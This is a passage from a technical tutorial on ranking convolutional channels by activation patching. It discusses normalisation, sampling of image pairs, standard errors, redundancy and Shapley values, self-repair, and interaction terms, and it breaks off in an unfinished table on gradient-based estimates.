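In a network with a linear read-out, the normalised effects of all channels in the layer add up to 1. As before, patching channel $c$ changes $y$ by $u_c\,(z_c(s) - z_c(b))$, its weight gap times the change in its average activation. Summing over the channels gives

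$$\sum_c u_c\,\big(z_c(s) - z_c(b)\big) = y(s) - y(b),$$

because the constant $k$ in $y = k + \sum_c u_c z_c$ cancels. The right-hand side is the denominator of $R_c$, so $\sum_c R_c = 1$. In the earlier four-channel example, the patching effects 4, 1, 2 and 0 add up to 7, which is the gap between 3.5 and −3.5. Each $R_c$ is then a true share of the gap. When non-linear layers follow, the sum can be well above or below 1, and "this channel accounts for 12.5 per cent of the difference" is no longer a safe reading.

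For a single pair of images, normalising cannot change the ranking, because it divides every channel's effect by the same number. Over several pairs it can, depending on whether one averages the ratios of effect to gap or divides the mean effect by the mean gap. Suppose two pairs have gaps of 10 and 0.5. Patching channel A has an effect of 1 on each pair, while patching channel B has effects of 3 and 0.2. A's ratios are 0.1 and 2, with a mean of 1.05, and B's are 0.3 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.35, so averaging the ratios ranks A first. Dividing the mean effect by the mean gap of 5.25 gives 0.19 for A and 0.30 for B, which ranks B first.

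The mean of ratios gives the most weight to pairs with the smallest gaps, and a single pair with a gap close to zero can determine the whole ranking. Such pairs are often the ones where the network confuses the two digits. The ratio of means ranks the channels in the same order as their raw average effects, because the denominator is the same for every channel. It is therefore the safer choice for ranking channels within one network, and normalisation is mostly useful for comparing effect sizes between networks whose logits differ in scale.

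Some programs also *clip* the ratio, setting values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, clips because a bounded score permits confidence intervals with guarantees, and argues that extreme values often come from unnatural activations. Clipping does little harm when scoring groups of components that recover most of the gap, but it is less suitable for single channels, whose effects are small and change sign. A channel that scores +0.2 on half the pairs and −0.2 on the rest averages 0 without clipping and 0.1 with it. A channel whose score is always negative gets 0 after clipping, the same as a channel with no effect.

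### Which images, pairs and classes

A score based on 500 pairs is an estimate of an average over all the pairs that could have come up. Asiaee writes this target out explicitly, as

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,\big[\,Y(X,I)\,\big],$$

where $X$ is an input from a stated population $\mathcal{D}$, $I$ is an intervention from a stated population $\Pi$, and $Y$ is the measured score. Changing either population changes the quantity being estimated, even if the code looks the same.

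The change can be large. Asiaee compared a network trained on handwritten digits with a reduced version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one hidden layer, swapping some hidden values between images in both networks and counting how often the two still predicted the same digit. When each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, the networks agreed on 99.0 per cent of trials. At 50 per cent, they agreed on 68.9 per cent. The claim that the reduced network behaves like the original is therefore well supported only for mild swaps.

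For the digit classifier, the target population needs decisions on at least the following points.

- *Direction.* Copying from a 7 into a 1 usually raises the logit difference, and copying from a 1 into a 7 usually lowers it. With a linear read-out the two effects are exactly opposite, so an average over both directions is zero for every channel unless the experimenter flips the sign of one.
- *Mistakes.* Keeping only images that the network classifies correctly avoids tiny or reversed gaps. It also means that the ranking describes only the cases where the network succeeds.
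- *Classes.* Ten digits give 90 ordered pairs of classes. A channel that mattered only for telling 7s from 1s, with an effect of 4 in each direction, would average 0.09 over all 90. It might rank first on one question and near the middle on the other.
- *Pairing.* Matching the pairs by thickness and slant keeps those differences out of the effects, but it may leave out unusual handwriting, because an unusual 7 may have no matching 1.

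### Effects that cancel

A channel whose effect is +3 on half the pairs and −3 on the other half has a signed average of 0 and an absolute average of 3. The signed average measures whether the channel systematically favours 7, while the absolute average measures how much the output depends on the channel on individual pairs. A channel that responds to horizontal strokes could easily behave like this. If some writers put a foot under their 1s and others don't, patching from a 7 would add a horizontal stroke in some pairs and remove one in others.

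A drawback of averaging absolute values is that the score can't be negative and opposite effects can't cancel. A channel with effects of about ±0.5 in no consistent direction scores 0.5, while a channel with a steady effect of +0.4 scores 0.4. The steady channel ranks lower, even though it distinguishes 7s from 1s and the other doesn't. More images won't fix this, because the effects really vary between pairs and the variation isn't measurement error.

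Sorting by signed average can also mislead. A channel with an average of −2 ranks below all the channels that do nothing, although the network depends on it heavily. Sorting by the absolute value of the signed average avoids this. Reporting the signed average together with the standard deviation of the effects distinguishes all of these cases and requires no extra measurements.

### What an average conceals

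The best evidence on this from convolutional networks is a 2018 study by Zhou and colleagues. They trained AlexNet and ResNet18, a deeper network with residual blocks, from scratch on ImageNet (1,000 object classes) and on Places (365 scene classes), then removed one channel at a time. For each channel, they recorded the drop in overall accuracy and the drop for each class, using 50 test images per class for ImageNet and 200 for Places. Because every class within a dataset has the same number of test images, the overall drop is the mean of the class drops.

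That arithmetic is why removing the bed channel described earlier barely changed overall accuracy. The removal lowered accuracy by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms, but averaged over 365 classes, those losses add only 0.1 points to the overall drop. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, which is 0.14 points overall, and also lowered accuracy on fountains and hot springs. In the last convolutional layer of the Places network, no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point, but more than half of the removals lowered accuracy on some class by more than 10 points. Some classes improved slightly after a removal, which makes the mean drop even smaller.

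The largest of 365 class drops is partly due to chance. Suppose that removing a channel turned 5 per cent of images from right to wrong and 5 per cent from wrong to right, at random and with no real effect on any class. With 200 images per class, each class drop would have a standard error of 2.2 points, and the largest of the 365 would typically be 6 or 7 points. With 50 images per class and 1,000 classes, the largest drop would be about 14 points. Some of the drops just above 10 points may therefore be mostly noise, depending on how many images actually change between right and wrong. Losses of 23 and 50 points are far beyond this range, and chance would not make the damaged classes match what the channel responds to.

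Averaging over images can hide as much as averaging over classes. In *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, Rathi and Yu patched single channels in GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier. They took 256 photographs and added to each a pattern too faint for people to see, which made the network classify it as a different, randomly chosen object. They used the altered photograph as the base image and the original as the source. For each pair, they patched every channel of every convolutional layer and computed the normalised effect on the difference between the logits of the correct and false classes.

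On a typical pair, one channel had a much larger effect than average. In the paper's example, a channel near the end of the network had an effect of 0.208, while the mean over all channels was 0.002. Across the 256 pairs, the top channel exceeded the mean by 0.200. The top channel usually differed between pairs, and 184 different channels ranked first at least once. Nearly all of them were in the later part of the network.

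Averaging would have almost erased these effects. A channel with an effect of 0.2 on one pair and 0.002 on the other 255 averages 0.0028, which is hard to distinguish from the average of a channel that never mattered. Rathi and Yu also report a statistical test showing that the top effect is greater than zero, but this adds little evidence, because the largest of thousands of numbers scattered around zero would also be positive. The top channel's effect is a hundred times the mean, which is stronger evidence that this channel stood out.

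These results probably overstate how much a 7-against-1 ranking would vary. Every pair had its own correct class and false class, so the 256 experiments measured 256 different logit differences. When Rathi and Yu fixed the original photograph and varied only the false class, the number of different winners fell to 54. When they fixed the false class and varied the photograph, it was 87. They did not fix both classes at once, as a 7-against-1 ranking would. Still, 87 winners with one class fixed suggest that a ranking should include some measure of how the effects are distributed, such as the share of pairs on which each channel is among the top five.

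*RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to rankings of neurons in language models, that similar averages may come from a steady contribution on all inputs or a strong one on a few. It therefore ranks neurons by a cautious estimate of the average, roughly the mean minus a multiple of its uncertainty. For example, a channel with an effect of 0.5 on every pair has the same average as a channel with an effect of 5 on a tenth of the pairs and 0 on the rest. With 100 pairs, the uneven channel's average has a standard error of 0.15, so its lower 95 per cent bound is about 0.25, while the steady channel's is still 0.5.

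With 10,000 pairs, the bound for the uneven channel rises to about 0.48, and the distinction almost disappears. The lower bound helps prevent a few images with unusually large effects from inflating a channel's score in a small sample, but it penalises unevenness less as the sample grows. In tests on the model Qwen3-4B, Wang and colleagues suppressed the top 1 per cent of feed-forward neurons for programming and scored how selectively this damaged the model's programming ability. Neurons chosen by the cautious ranking scored 2.65, a modest gain over the 2.26 for those chosen by the plain mean.

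### Standard errors when pairs share images

For $N$ independent pairs, the standard error of a channel's score is $s/\sqrt{N}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of its effects. If $s$ is 2 and $N$ is 500, the standard error is 0.09, and a score of 0.40 has a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.18.

When two channels are measured on the same images, it is better to compare them by subtracting one channel's effect from the other's on each pair and computing the standard error of these differences. Checking whether their intervals overlap loses information because it ignores the correlation between their effects. If that correlation is 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.06, against 0.13 if one treats the effects as independent. A gap of 0.15 between two scores is then fairly convincing, even though the separate intervals overlap heavily.

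However, the number of pairs is often misleading. With 50 images of a 7 and 50 of a 1, we can form 2,500 pairs, but we have only 100 images. If the read-out is linear and the channel's contribution $u_c z_c$ has a standard deviation of 1 within each class, the effect on a pair is the contribution on the 7 minus the contribution on the 1, which has a standard deviation of about 1.41. Dividing by $\sqrt{2500}$ gives a standard error of 0.028. The correct value is $\sqrt{1/50 + 1/50}$, or 0.2, which is seven times as large. One odd-looking 7 appears in 50 of the pairs and shifts the measured effect in the same direction in all of them.

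*Bootstrapping by image* deals with this. The experimenter draws 50 of the 7s at random, with replacement, and does the same with the 1s. The new lists define 2,500 pairs, and averaging the stored effects for those pairs gives a new score for every channel. After 1,000 repetitions, the spread of a channel's scores shows its uncertainty. The procedure needs no further forward passes if the program stored the effect of every channel on every pair and not just the running averages. Each repetition has to use the same draw of images for all channels, so that the comparison between channels stays paired.

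The same problem affects language models. For programming, Wang and colleagues based their uncertainty estimates on 98,560 observations, but these were individual words and symbols in the model's answers to only 378 tasks. Observations within one answer probably resemble each other, and if so, the uncertainty estimates in their cautious ranking are too small.

Asiaee offers intervals that hold for any score between 0 and 1, whatever its distribution. For a half-width of $\varepsilon$ and an error rate of $\delta$, the simplest version needs $\log(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ independent trials. A half-width of 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence takes 738 trials. Small effects require narrower intervals, and a half-width of 0.01 takes more than 18,000. If the standard deviation is only 0.05, the ordinary formula gives a half-width of 0.01 with about 100 pairs. Asiaee also tested intervals that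 adapt to the observed variance, which needed between a tenth and a thirtieth as many trials as the simple ones. These also stay valid if the experimenter keeps checking the results and stops when the ranking seems settled, whereas ordinary intervals assume that the number of images was fixed in advance.

### Ranks, ties and lucky winners

The bootstrap can give intervals for the channels' ranks, which are the procedure's result, as well as standard errors for their scores. We rank the channels again in each repetition, and each channel's interval covers the middle 95 per cent of its ranks. A channel that clearly ranks first might have an interval from 1 to 2, while one in the middle of the list might have an interval from 14 to 47.

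Intervals this wide are normal when most channels have little effect. If 40 of the 64 channels have true effects within 0.02 of zero and the standard error is 0.05, the order of those 40 is almost entirely random and would change with a new set of images. The bootstrap can understate this randomness because each repetition starts from the observed scores and tends to reproduce their order, even where the true effects are equal.

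A more cautious method compares the channels two at a time. If 5 channels are reliably above a given channel and 20 are reliably below it, its rank is between 6 and 44. With 64 channels there are 2,016 comparisons, so each must meet a much stricter standard than 95 per cent confidence. This method gives wider intervals, which show clearly which parts of the ranking are informative.

Channels can also tie exactly. After ReLU, some may be zero on every image of a 7 or a 1, so patching them has an effect of exactly 0. Sorting programs often leave tied entries in their original order, which here is the order of the channel numbers. Giving the tied channels the same average rank keeps readers from mistaking that order for a difference in effect.

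Choosing the highest score introduces a different bias. Suppose that none of the 64 channels has any effect and that each score has a standard error of 0.1. The largest score will still be about 0.23 on average. When some effects are real, the error in the top channel's score is still likely to be positive, so the score tends to overstate the channel's effect. Asiaee notes that uncorrected intervals are too optimistic after this kind of selection and suggests dividing the permitted error rate by the number of channels. For 64 channels, this correction raises the 738 trials above to about 1,570.

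A simpler remedy is to split the images into two sets before starting, choose the top channels using the first set, and measure their effects on the second. The split has to be by image rather than by pair, because a pair in the second set that shares its 7 with a pair in the first is not independent evidence. A top channel that keeps most of its score on the second set probably didn't rank highly just by chance.

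### How many images a ranking needs

Wang and colleagues measured how quickly a ranking settles as tasks are added. They scored the neurons of Qwen3-4B on the 378 programming tasks and selected the top 1 per cent in each layer. They repeated the selection with fewer tasks and computed its *Jaccard overlap* with the full selection, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Their score measured how far each neuron's output pointed in the same direction as the total output of its part of the layer, and did not involve an intervention.

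| Tasks used | Feed-forward, top 1% | Feed-forward, top 10% | Attention, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 300 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The feed-forward part of each layer has 9,728 neurons, so its top 1 per cent is 97 neurons. An overlap of 0.58 means that roughly 71 of these had already been selected after ten tasks, and an overlap of 0.82 means that about 87 had been selected after a hundred. The strongest neurons are therefore selected early, but it takes many more tasks to identify the last few.

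The figures overstate the stability in one respect, because every smaller set of tasks was part of the full set. The overlap therefore had to reach 1 at the end, and at 300 tasks the two selections already shared almost four fifths of their data. Two separate samples of 100 tasks would probably overlap by less than 0.82. Each task also yielded about 260 observations, one for each piece of text that the model wrote, whereas an image pair gives a single effect per channel. An image experiment could therefore need more than 100 pairs to reach the same stability, though the noise in patching effects may be quite different from the noise in this score.

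The results also didn't improve steadily as the selection became more stable. When Wang and colleagues suppressed the selected neurons, the selectivity of the damage rose and fell irregularly for small and medium numbers of tasks, and was greatest with all 378. Replacing even a few neurons near the selection cutoff may change the intervention's effect.

Noise varies with the network and the output measure, so the best way to decide how many images to use is to test the network in question. One can rank the channels on two non-overlapping sets of 50 images, measure how well the two rankings agree, and repeat with sets of 100 and 200. If agreement is still rising at the largest size, the ranking needs more images. The agreement between two rankings of the same network is the ranking's reliability, and it limits how closely the ranking can be expected to match that of a network trained from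 another seed.

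## Channels that back each other up or work only together

A channel's place near the bottom of a reliable ranking implies that the network doesn't need it only if four premises hold.

1. Overwriting the channel alone barely changed the output.
2. The overwrite took away everything the channel contributed.
3. The channel's effect would be just as small if other channels had changed too.
4. Small effects stay small when added up over all the channels near the bottom.

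Whether the first premise holds depends on the images and the output measure, and whether the second holds depends on the replacement value. The third is exactly true when only averaging and a linear layer follow the channels, because each channel's contribution is then a separate term in a sum. It can fail if a ReLU receives input from several channels. The fourth can fail because small effects add up. If 40 channels each contribute 0.05 to the logit difference, removing them all lowers it by 2.

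### Two channels, two directions

Suppose that the later layers turn channels $a$ and $b$ into a score for the digit 7 equal to $\max(a,b)$. A single ReLU is enough, since $\max(a,b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$. Both channels are 1 on an image of a 7 (the good run) and 0 on an image of a 1 (the corrupted run). Corrupting $a$ in the good run gives $\max(0,1) = 1$, so the score doesn't change. Restoring $a$ in the corrupted run gives $\max(1,0) = 1$, which is the full score. If the later layers compute $\min(a,b)$ instead, corrupting $a$ in the good run lowers the score to 0, and restoring $a$ in the corrupted run leaves it at 0.

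| Score for 7 | One channel corrupted in the good run | One channel restored in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| $\max(a,b)$ | 1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| $\min(a,b)$ | 1 to 0 | 0 to 0 |
| $(a+b)/2$ | 1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |

A channel is *necessary* if the good run fails without it, and *sufficient* if restoring it alone brings the good result back. Under the maximum, each channel is sufficient and neither is necessary, which makes them *redundant*. Under the minimum, each is necessary and neither is sufficient. Patching corrupted values into the good run, or *noising*, tests necessity. Patching good values into the corrupted run, or *denoising*, tests sufficiency. A noising ranking would put both redundant channels last, and a denoising ranking would put last the two that work only together. (Redundancy is also one possible reason why networks trained from different seeds rank their channels differently.)

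Which run counts as good depends on the question. If we ask what makes the network recognise a 1, the corrupted run becomes the good one, and $\max(a,b)$ is low only when both channels are low. The two channels redundant for a 7 are therefore both necessary for a 1. Patching 7s into 1s, as in the formula for $E_c$, tests whether a channel is sufficient for a 7 and whether it is necessary for a 1.

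Channels can also look redundant when they don't interact, if the experimenter records only the predicted digit. Suppose two channels each add 1.5 to the logit difference (7 minus 1) when the image is a 7 and nothing when it is a 1, and a constant adds −1. The logit difference is then 2 for the 7 and −1 for the 1. Patching one channel from the 7 into the 1 raises the difference to 0.5, which changes the prediction to 7. Removing one channel from the 7 lowers the difference to 0.5, which leaves the prediction at 7. Judged by the predicted digit, each channel is sufficient but not necessary, even though both interventions change the logit difference by 1.5.

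*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) extends the earlier contrast between patching and zeroing. For any number of components, two or more, Khemais constructs an input pair on which patching any one component flips the decision but ablating any one does not. The experiments used small transformers, but the proof requires only additive contributions and a linear read-out, so it also applies to the last convolutional layer of the digit classifier.

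### Averaging over every order

The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, gives credit in both two-channel cases. We start with all channels corrupted, restore them one at a time in some order, and credit each channel with the change in output when it is restored. A channel's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders.

Under the maximum, restoring the first channel raises the score from 0 to 1, and restoring the second adds nothing. Each channel comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of one half. Under the minimum, restoring the first channel adds nothing and restoring the second raises the score from 0 to 1, so each again has a value of one half. The Shapley value therefore detects channels that noising or denoising would miss, but it does not show whether they are redundant or work only together.

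For a set $N$ of $n$ channels, let $V(S)$ be the performance when only the channels in $S$ are intact. The value of channel $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}.$$

The values of all channels add up to $V(N) - V(\emptyset)$, the gap between the intact network and one with every channel replaced. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) favour this formula because it is the only way of dividing up the performance that also meets three other conditions: a channel that never changes the performance gets zero, two interchangeable channels get the same value, and when two performance measures are added together, so are each channel's values.

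With 64 channels there are about $1.8\times10^{19}$ subsets, so one has to sample. Ghorbani and Zou's program removes the filters one by one in a random order and records the change in performance at each step. It replaces each removed filter's output with its mean over validation images and never retrains the network. Two shortcuts reduce the computation. Once performance falls below a threshold, the program records a change of zero for each filter remaining in that order. It also keeps a confidence interval for each filter, and continues sampling only the filters that are not yet clearly inside or outside the top 100.

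Ghorbani and Zou trained SqueezeNet, a network with 2,976 filters, to classify faces by gender. The second shortcut reduced the samples needed for most of these filters from around 100,000 to under 10,000, and the resulting values had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from plain sampling. For the digit classifier, one could draw a new channel order for each image pair. That takes about 64 passes per pair, the same as overwriting the channels one at a time, though the estimates are noisier.

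The main results come from Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 filters. Removing the ten filters with the highest values reduced its accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8 per cent. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou also computed values for individual classes and show results for four (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell). Removing the filters with the highest values damaged recognition of these classes more than removing the filters that did the most damage when removed individually. This is direct evidence from a convolutional network that taking combinations into account can improve a ranking, although four classes are a small sample.

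They also trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout on whole filters, expecting it to encourage redundancy. The Shapley values moved closer to zero, and the network withstood the removal of high-value filters better, though removing the top 30 still destroyed its performance.

One objection to the Shapley value is that most of the network states it averages over never occur in ordinary use. With 64 channels, a channel's effect in the intact network makes up only 1/64 of the average. In nearly nine out of ten orders, at least seven other channels are removed before the one being measured. With 17,216 filters, the intact network has almost no weight, and a filter could get a high value because of its effect in a badly damaged network.

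The threshold partly answers this objection, because it excludes any effect that occurs after the network has stopped working. The removal tests also started from the intact network, so the Shapley values did predict damage there. Every single-channel score depends on some reference state, which is only the intact network for noising and only the fully corrupted one for denoising. But a channel's effect in the intact network measures what it does in normal operation more directly than its Shapley value does.

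### Removing channels in groups

Removing several channels together can test the third and fourth premises directly. Zhou and colleagues did this in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. For each class, they removed channels one at a time, each time choosing the channel whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class, given the channels already removed. On average, removing five channels lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 per cent, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40 per cent. Removing random channels had a negligible effect.

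Measuring the remaining channels' effects again after each removal can reveal a backup channel once its partner is gone. The search can still miss a redundant pair, because removing either channel first does no damage, so the search may never select either one.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested whether groups of channels were necessary or sufficient for recognising a class of scene. They used VGG-16, a convolutional classifier trained on 365 kinds of scene, and studied the 512 channels in its last convolutional layer. For a given class, they ranked the channels by how much zeroing each one alone reduced accuracy on that class in the training images. They then zeroed groups of channels and measured, on separate images, how accurately the network told the class from all others, a task on which guessing would score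 50 per cent.

| Channels removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

As a group, the 20 channels were necessary for recognising ski resorts and nearly sufficient. Results were similar across all 365 classes. On average, removing a class's top 20 channels left its accuracy at 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Channels that matter little for one class can still matter for others. The last row of the table shows that without the 492 channels, the network can still recognise ski resorts but almost nothing else.

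These results are evidence against widespread backup in that layer. If the other 492 channels had duplicated the information about ski resorts, accuracy would have stayed high after the top 20 were removed. Bau and colleagues found these groups by removing one channel at a time, which also supports single-channel rankings. They didn't test every combination, so some of the 20 could still back each other up.

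In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) chose groups of filters without intervening on them. They stored statistics about each filter in structured records called Manifestation Units. For a network with 224 filters trained on CIFAR-10, they selected filters that responded more selectively to the target class than to any other. Zeroing eight of these at a time lowered accuracy by 38.3 points on images that the intact network had classified correctly, compared with 3.6 points for eight random filters.

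The gap between selected and random filters was 11.2 points for groups of three, 25.3 for groups of five and 34.7 for groups of eight. The fourth and fifth filters added about 7 points each, compared with under 4 for each of the first three. The filters may back each other up, but the pattern could equally arise because accuracy doesn't change until a weakened logit changes the answer. Deer, which had the fewest selective filters of the ten classes, were an exception, with a gap of only 4.7 points for eight filters.

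Chouman and colleagues also tested sufficiency by multiplying the selected filters' activations by 30, 50 or 70 on images of other classes. The prediction switched to the target class in 76.3 per cent of trials, compared with 6.7 per cent for random filters. This is weaker evidence than the zeroing test. Activations 30 times their usual size are far outside the normal range, so the result doesn't show that the filters' ordinary values would be sufficient. Random filters are also not an ideal control, because multiplying a filter's output has no effect if that output is zero. Random filters with similar activity would be a fairer comparison.

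### Backups and counterweights in later layers

When an experimenter overwrites a channel, channels in later layers may change in ways that partly offset the loss. Language model researchers call this *self-repair*.

The best-known example is in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John described earlier. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three attention heads that help write the correct name changes a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing those three along with eight backup heads identified in earlier research does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

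Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on the intact network can fail to distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component. For example, suppose the score is $\max(a,b)$, with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$ on every 7, and a third channel is also always 1 but isn't connected to the score. Neither changing $b$ slightly nor removing it affects the score, so $b$ looks like the unconnected channel. Once $a$ is zero, the score depends entirely on $b$.

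To find backup components, Gong and colleagues measure each component's effect twice, once with the main components present and once with them removed, and rank components by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a backup head above a randomly chosen other head about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score based on the intact model and 60 per cent for removing heads one at a time. They then repeated the test with 16 other sets of three heads, chosen so that removing them did similar damage at a similar depth. The figure fell to 40 per cent, so the method's result depended on which heads were removed and not just on the model being weakened.

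The method requires the experimenter to choose the main components in advance. In the digit classifier, one could remove the five highest-ranked channels, rank the other 59 again, and see which have risen. That takes about 30,000 more passes for 500 image pairs.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that a backup does not have to switch on, because the later components were already opposing the removed one and its removal ends that opposition. For example, an early channel might add 3 to the logit difference directly while also causing a later channel to subtract 1. Removing the early channel lowers the logit difference by 2 instead of 3 because the later channel stops subtracting, which looks like compensation.

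One study tested whether later units act as a backup that switches on or as steady opposition, using four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their value on one statement to their value on a matched statement of the opposite kind, and measured the contribution of later units at each step. A backup's contribution should be absent at first and then rise, while steady opposition should fade in a straight line. Of 81 later units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those sloped in the direction expected of opposition. Lines fitted to three of the steps predicted two others fairly well, explaining between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance depending on the model. The straight lines held only between the two natural values, and the 81 units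 had been selected for their links to words about truth, so the proportion of opposing units may differ elsewhere.

Both backup and released opposition may exist. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, examined the heads in GPT-2 small that earlier research had labelled as backups. After the three main heads were removed, the effect of one backup grew from 0.05 to 0.31. Another went from harming the correct answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24, which looks more like released opposition. Three others had almost the same effect either way, so they may not be backups in this sense.

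Under self-repair, the effect score still correctly measures the effect of removing a channel, but it can be a poor estimate of the channel's direct contribution. In the example of opposition, removing the early channel has an effect of 2, while its direct contribution is 3.

### The interaction term

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also explain how far noising and denoising can disagree. In the notation used for the effect score, with a 7 as source $s$ and a 1 as base $b$, the denoising effect $D_c$ and the noising effect $N_c$ of channel $c$ are

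$$D_c = y\big(b;\, h_c \leftarrow h_c(s)\big) - y(b), \qquad N_c = y(s) - y\big(s;\, h_c \leftarrow h_c(b)\big).$$

Their difference is the *interaction term*,

$$I_c = N_c - D_c = y(s) - y\big(s;\, h_c \leftarrow h_c(b)\big) - y\big(b;\, h_c \leftarrow h_c(s)\big) + y(b).$$

$I_c$ measures how much the channel's effect depends on whether the rest of the network is processing the 7 or the 1. Under the maximum, $N_c$ is 0 and $D_c$ is 1, so $I_c$ is −1. Under the minimum, $I_c$ is +1, and under a plain average it is 0. The sign of $I_c$ therefore distinguishes these three cases, which the Shapley value does not.

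For smooth networks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is at most the product of how far the component's activation moves between the two inputs, how far everything that bypasses the component moves, and how strongly the later computation curves. The interaction is zero if the later computation is linear (apart from a constant) over the relevant range. In a ReLU network, this means that an interaction can arise only if some later ReLU switches on or off, or some max-pooling block picks a different position, between the four runs in the formula. With images as different as a 7 and a 1, such changes will happen often.

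Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of the language model GPT-2 small by noising and by denoising, and the two rankings disagreed more when the two inputs were less alike. When the inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On the sentences about Mary and John, the correlation was 0.919 when the two inputs swapped the names, but 0.509 when one of them used unrelated names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15.

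Denoising and noising each missed a different group of heads. The head that ranked first by denoising, with an effect of 2.575, ranked twelfth by noising, because an interaction of −2.281 reduced its effect to 0.294. This is close to the maximum case. Heads that detect the repeated name behaved more like the minimum case, with denoising effects near zero and clear noising effects, because they depend on other heads being active.

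Interactions between groups can even reverse an effect, which single-head scores can't predict. Removing the 118 heads outside the 26 known to perform the task lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when those 26 were intact, but raised it by 1.08 when they had already been removed.

There is also no established level below which an interaction is safe to ignore. Khemais measured a related term in five small transformers and found that a model that ignored the interaction tended to predict worse when the interaction was larger (a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 ablations). The first 14 ablations had suggested a clear cutoff between good and bad predictions, but it disappeared when Khemais added the other 25.

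### How much applies to convolutional networks

All the measurements of self-repair and interaction above come from transformers, so they don't show how common either is among convolutional channels. But the formula for $I_c$ applies to any network. For a convolutional channel, the paths that bypass it are the other channels in its layer and any shortcut around the layer in a residual block.

Interaction and compensation depend on what follows the layer. If only averaging and a linear layer follow, the interaction between channels in the logit difference is exactly zero and later layers cannot compensate. VGG-16 has three fully connected layers after its last convolution, so both are possible there, but the tests by Bau and colleagues found little sign of backup from outside the top 20 channels. Earlier layers have more computation after them, and these tests provide no evidence about those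 layers.

Patching in both directions gives $I_c$ for every channel and doubles the number of passes in the digit experiment from 32,000 to 64,000. Testing every pair of channels for interactions would take about a million passes, since 64 channels form 2,016 pairs. A more practical test is to remove all the low-ranked channels together and compare the damage with the sum of their separate effects. If the combined damage is also small, the network can do without the whole group on the images and output tested.

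## Cheaper scores and how well they predict the measured effect

Overwriting channels one at a time is practical in a small digit classifier, but the computation required grows quickly with the size of the network. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, count 4,224 convolutional feature maps in VGG-16. Overwriting each of them once on 6,000 images would take about 25 million forward passes. Many researchers therefore rank channels by a substitute score computed from gradients, weights or activations, without overwriting anything.

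A substitute score is useful for ranking only to the extent that it puts the channels in the same order as actual interventions would. Rank correlation is the usual measure of this agreement. It is 1 when the two orders are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

### Estimating the effect from the gradient

Training relies on a *backward pass*, which computes how fast an output changes with every activation in the network. The same computation can estimate the effect of an intervention. If we replace channel $c$'s feature map $h_c$ with another map $a$, a Taylor expansion gives

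$$y(h_c \leftarrow a) = y + \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_c(i,j)}\,\big(a(i,j) - h_c(i,j)\big) + \text{higher-order terms}.$$

Subtracting $y$ and dropping the higher-order terms leaves the first-order estimate of the effect,

$$\hat{E}_c = \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_c(i,j)}\,\big(a(i,j) - h_c(i,j)\big).$$

At each position, this multiplies the gradient by the replacement minus the current activation. Summing over the map gives one number for the channel.

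When $a$ is the channel's map on a source image, the method is called *attribution patching*. According to Cirillo and colleagues, it needs two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of images, however many channels there are. For the digit classifier with 500 pairs, that makes 1,000 forward and 500 backward passes, compared with 33,000 forward passes for actual patching. The same passes give estimates for every other layer.

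The estimate is exact if only averaging and a linear layer follow. With $P$ positions in the map, the gradient of the logit difference is $u_c/P$ at every position, so the sum is $u_c\,(z_c(s) - z_c(b))$, which is the true effect of patching. But interventions in such a layer take very little computation. The saving matters in earlier layers, where ReLUs follow and the estimate can fail.

Suppose that channel A affects the output through a ReLU, while channel B affects it directly, so that

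$$y = 2\max(0,\, a - 1) + 0.5\,b.$$

Both channels are 0 on the base image and 3 on the source image.

| Patch | True effect of A | Estimate for A | True effect of B | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
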